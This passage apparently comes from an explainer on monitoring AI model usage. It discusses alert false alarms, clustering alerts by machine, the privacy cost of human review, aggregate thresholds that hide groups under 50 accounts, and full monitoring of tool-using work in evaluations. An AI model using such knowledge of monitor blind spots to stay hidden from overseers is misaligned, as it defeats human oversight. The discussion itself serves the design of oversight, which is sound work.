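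False alarms can be easier to deal with when the misbehaviour is organised. Suppose the 10,000 false alerts fall randomly on 5,000 machines, an average of two each, and the 10 true ones all come from one machine. That machine will have about 12 alerts. The probability that any other machine reaches 12 by chance is less than 1 percent, so an analyst who counts alerts by machine can find the group before reading any transcripts. If the true cases were scattered, counting wouldn't help. Real false alarms also cluster, for instance on machines where staff test security tools, so the analyst would need to know what is normal for each machine.

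### The cost in privacy

When a monitor wrongly flags a session, a person usually reads an innocent customer's conversation. In the example, the first-stage monitor alone exposes 10,000 innocent sessions to reviewers, and adding the second stage reduces this to 100. Random sampling also intrudes on privacy, since reading 1 percent of 10 million sessions exposes 100,000. Linking records can be more intrusive than reading them, because it may connect a conversation with a payment card, a location and the customer's other activity.

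Aggregate analysis exposes less about individual customers. Software can count alerts or sort conversations into topics, and show analysts only the totals. To keep anyone from picking out an individual, it might hide every category with fewer than 50 users. But this also hides any group with fewer than 50 accounts, unless its members' activity falls into a larger category. A lower limit would reveal smaller groups, but also more about individual customers. One compromise is to let software search for small clusters, but require people to give a specific reason before they open the conversations, and record who opens them.

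Reading every transcript threatens privacy much less in a company's own tests. In evaluations such as ExploitGym, agents work on tasks the company has set, so the transcripts contain few private conversations, if any. OpenAI now aims to monitor all work in which a model can use tools.
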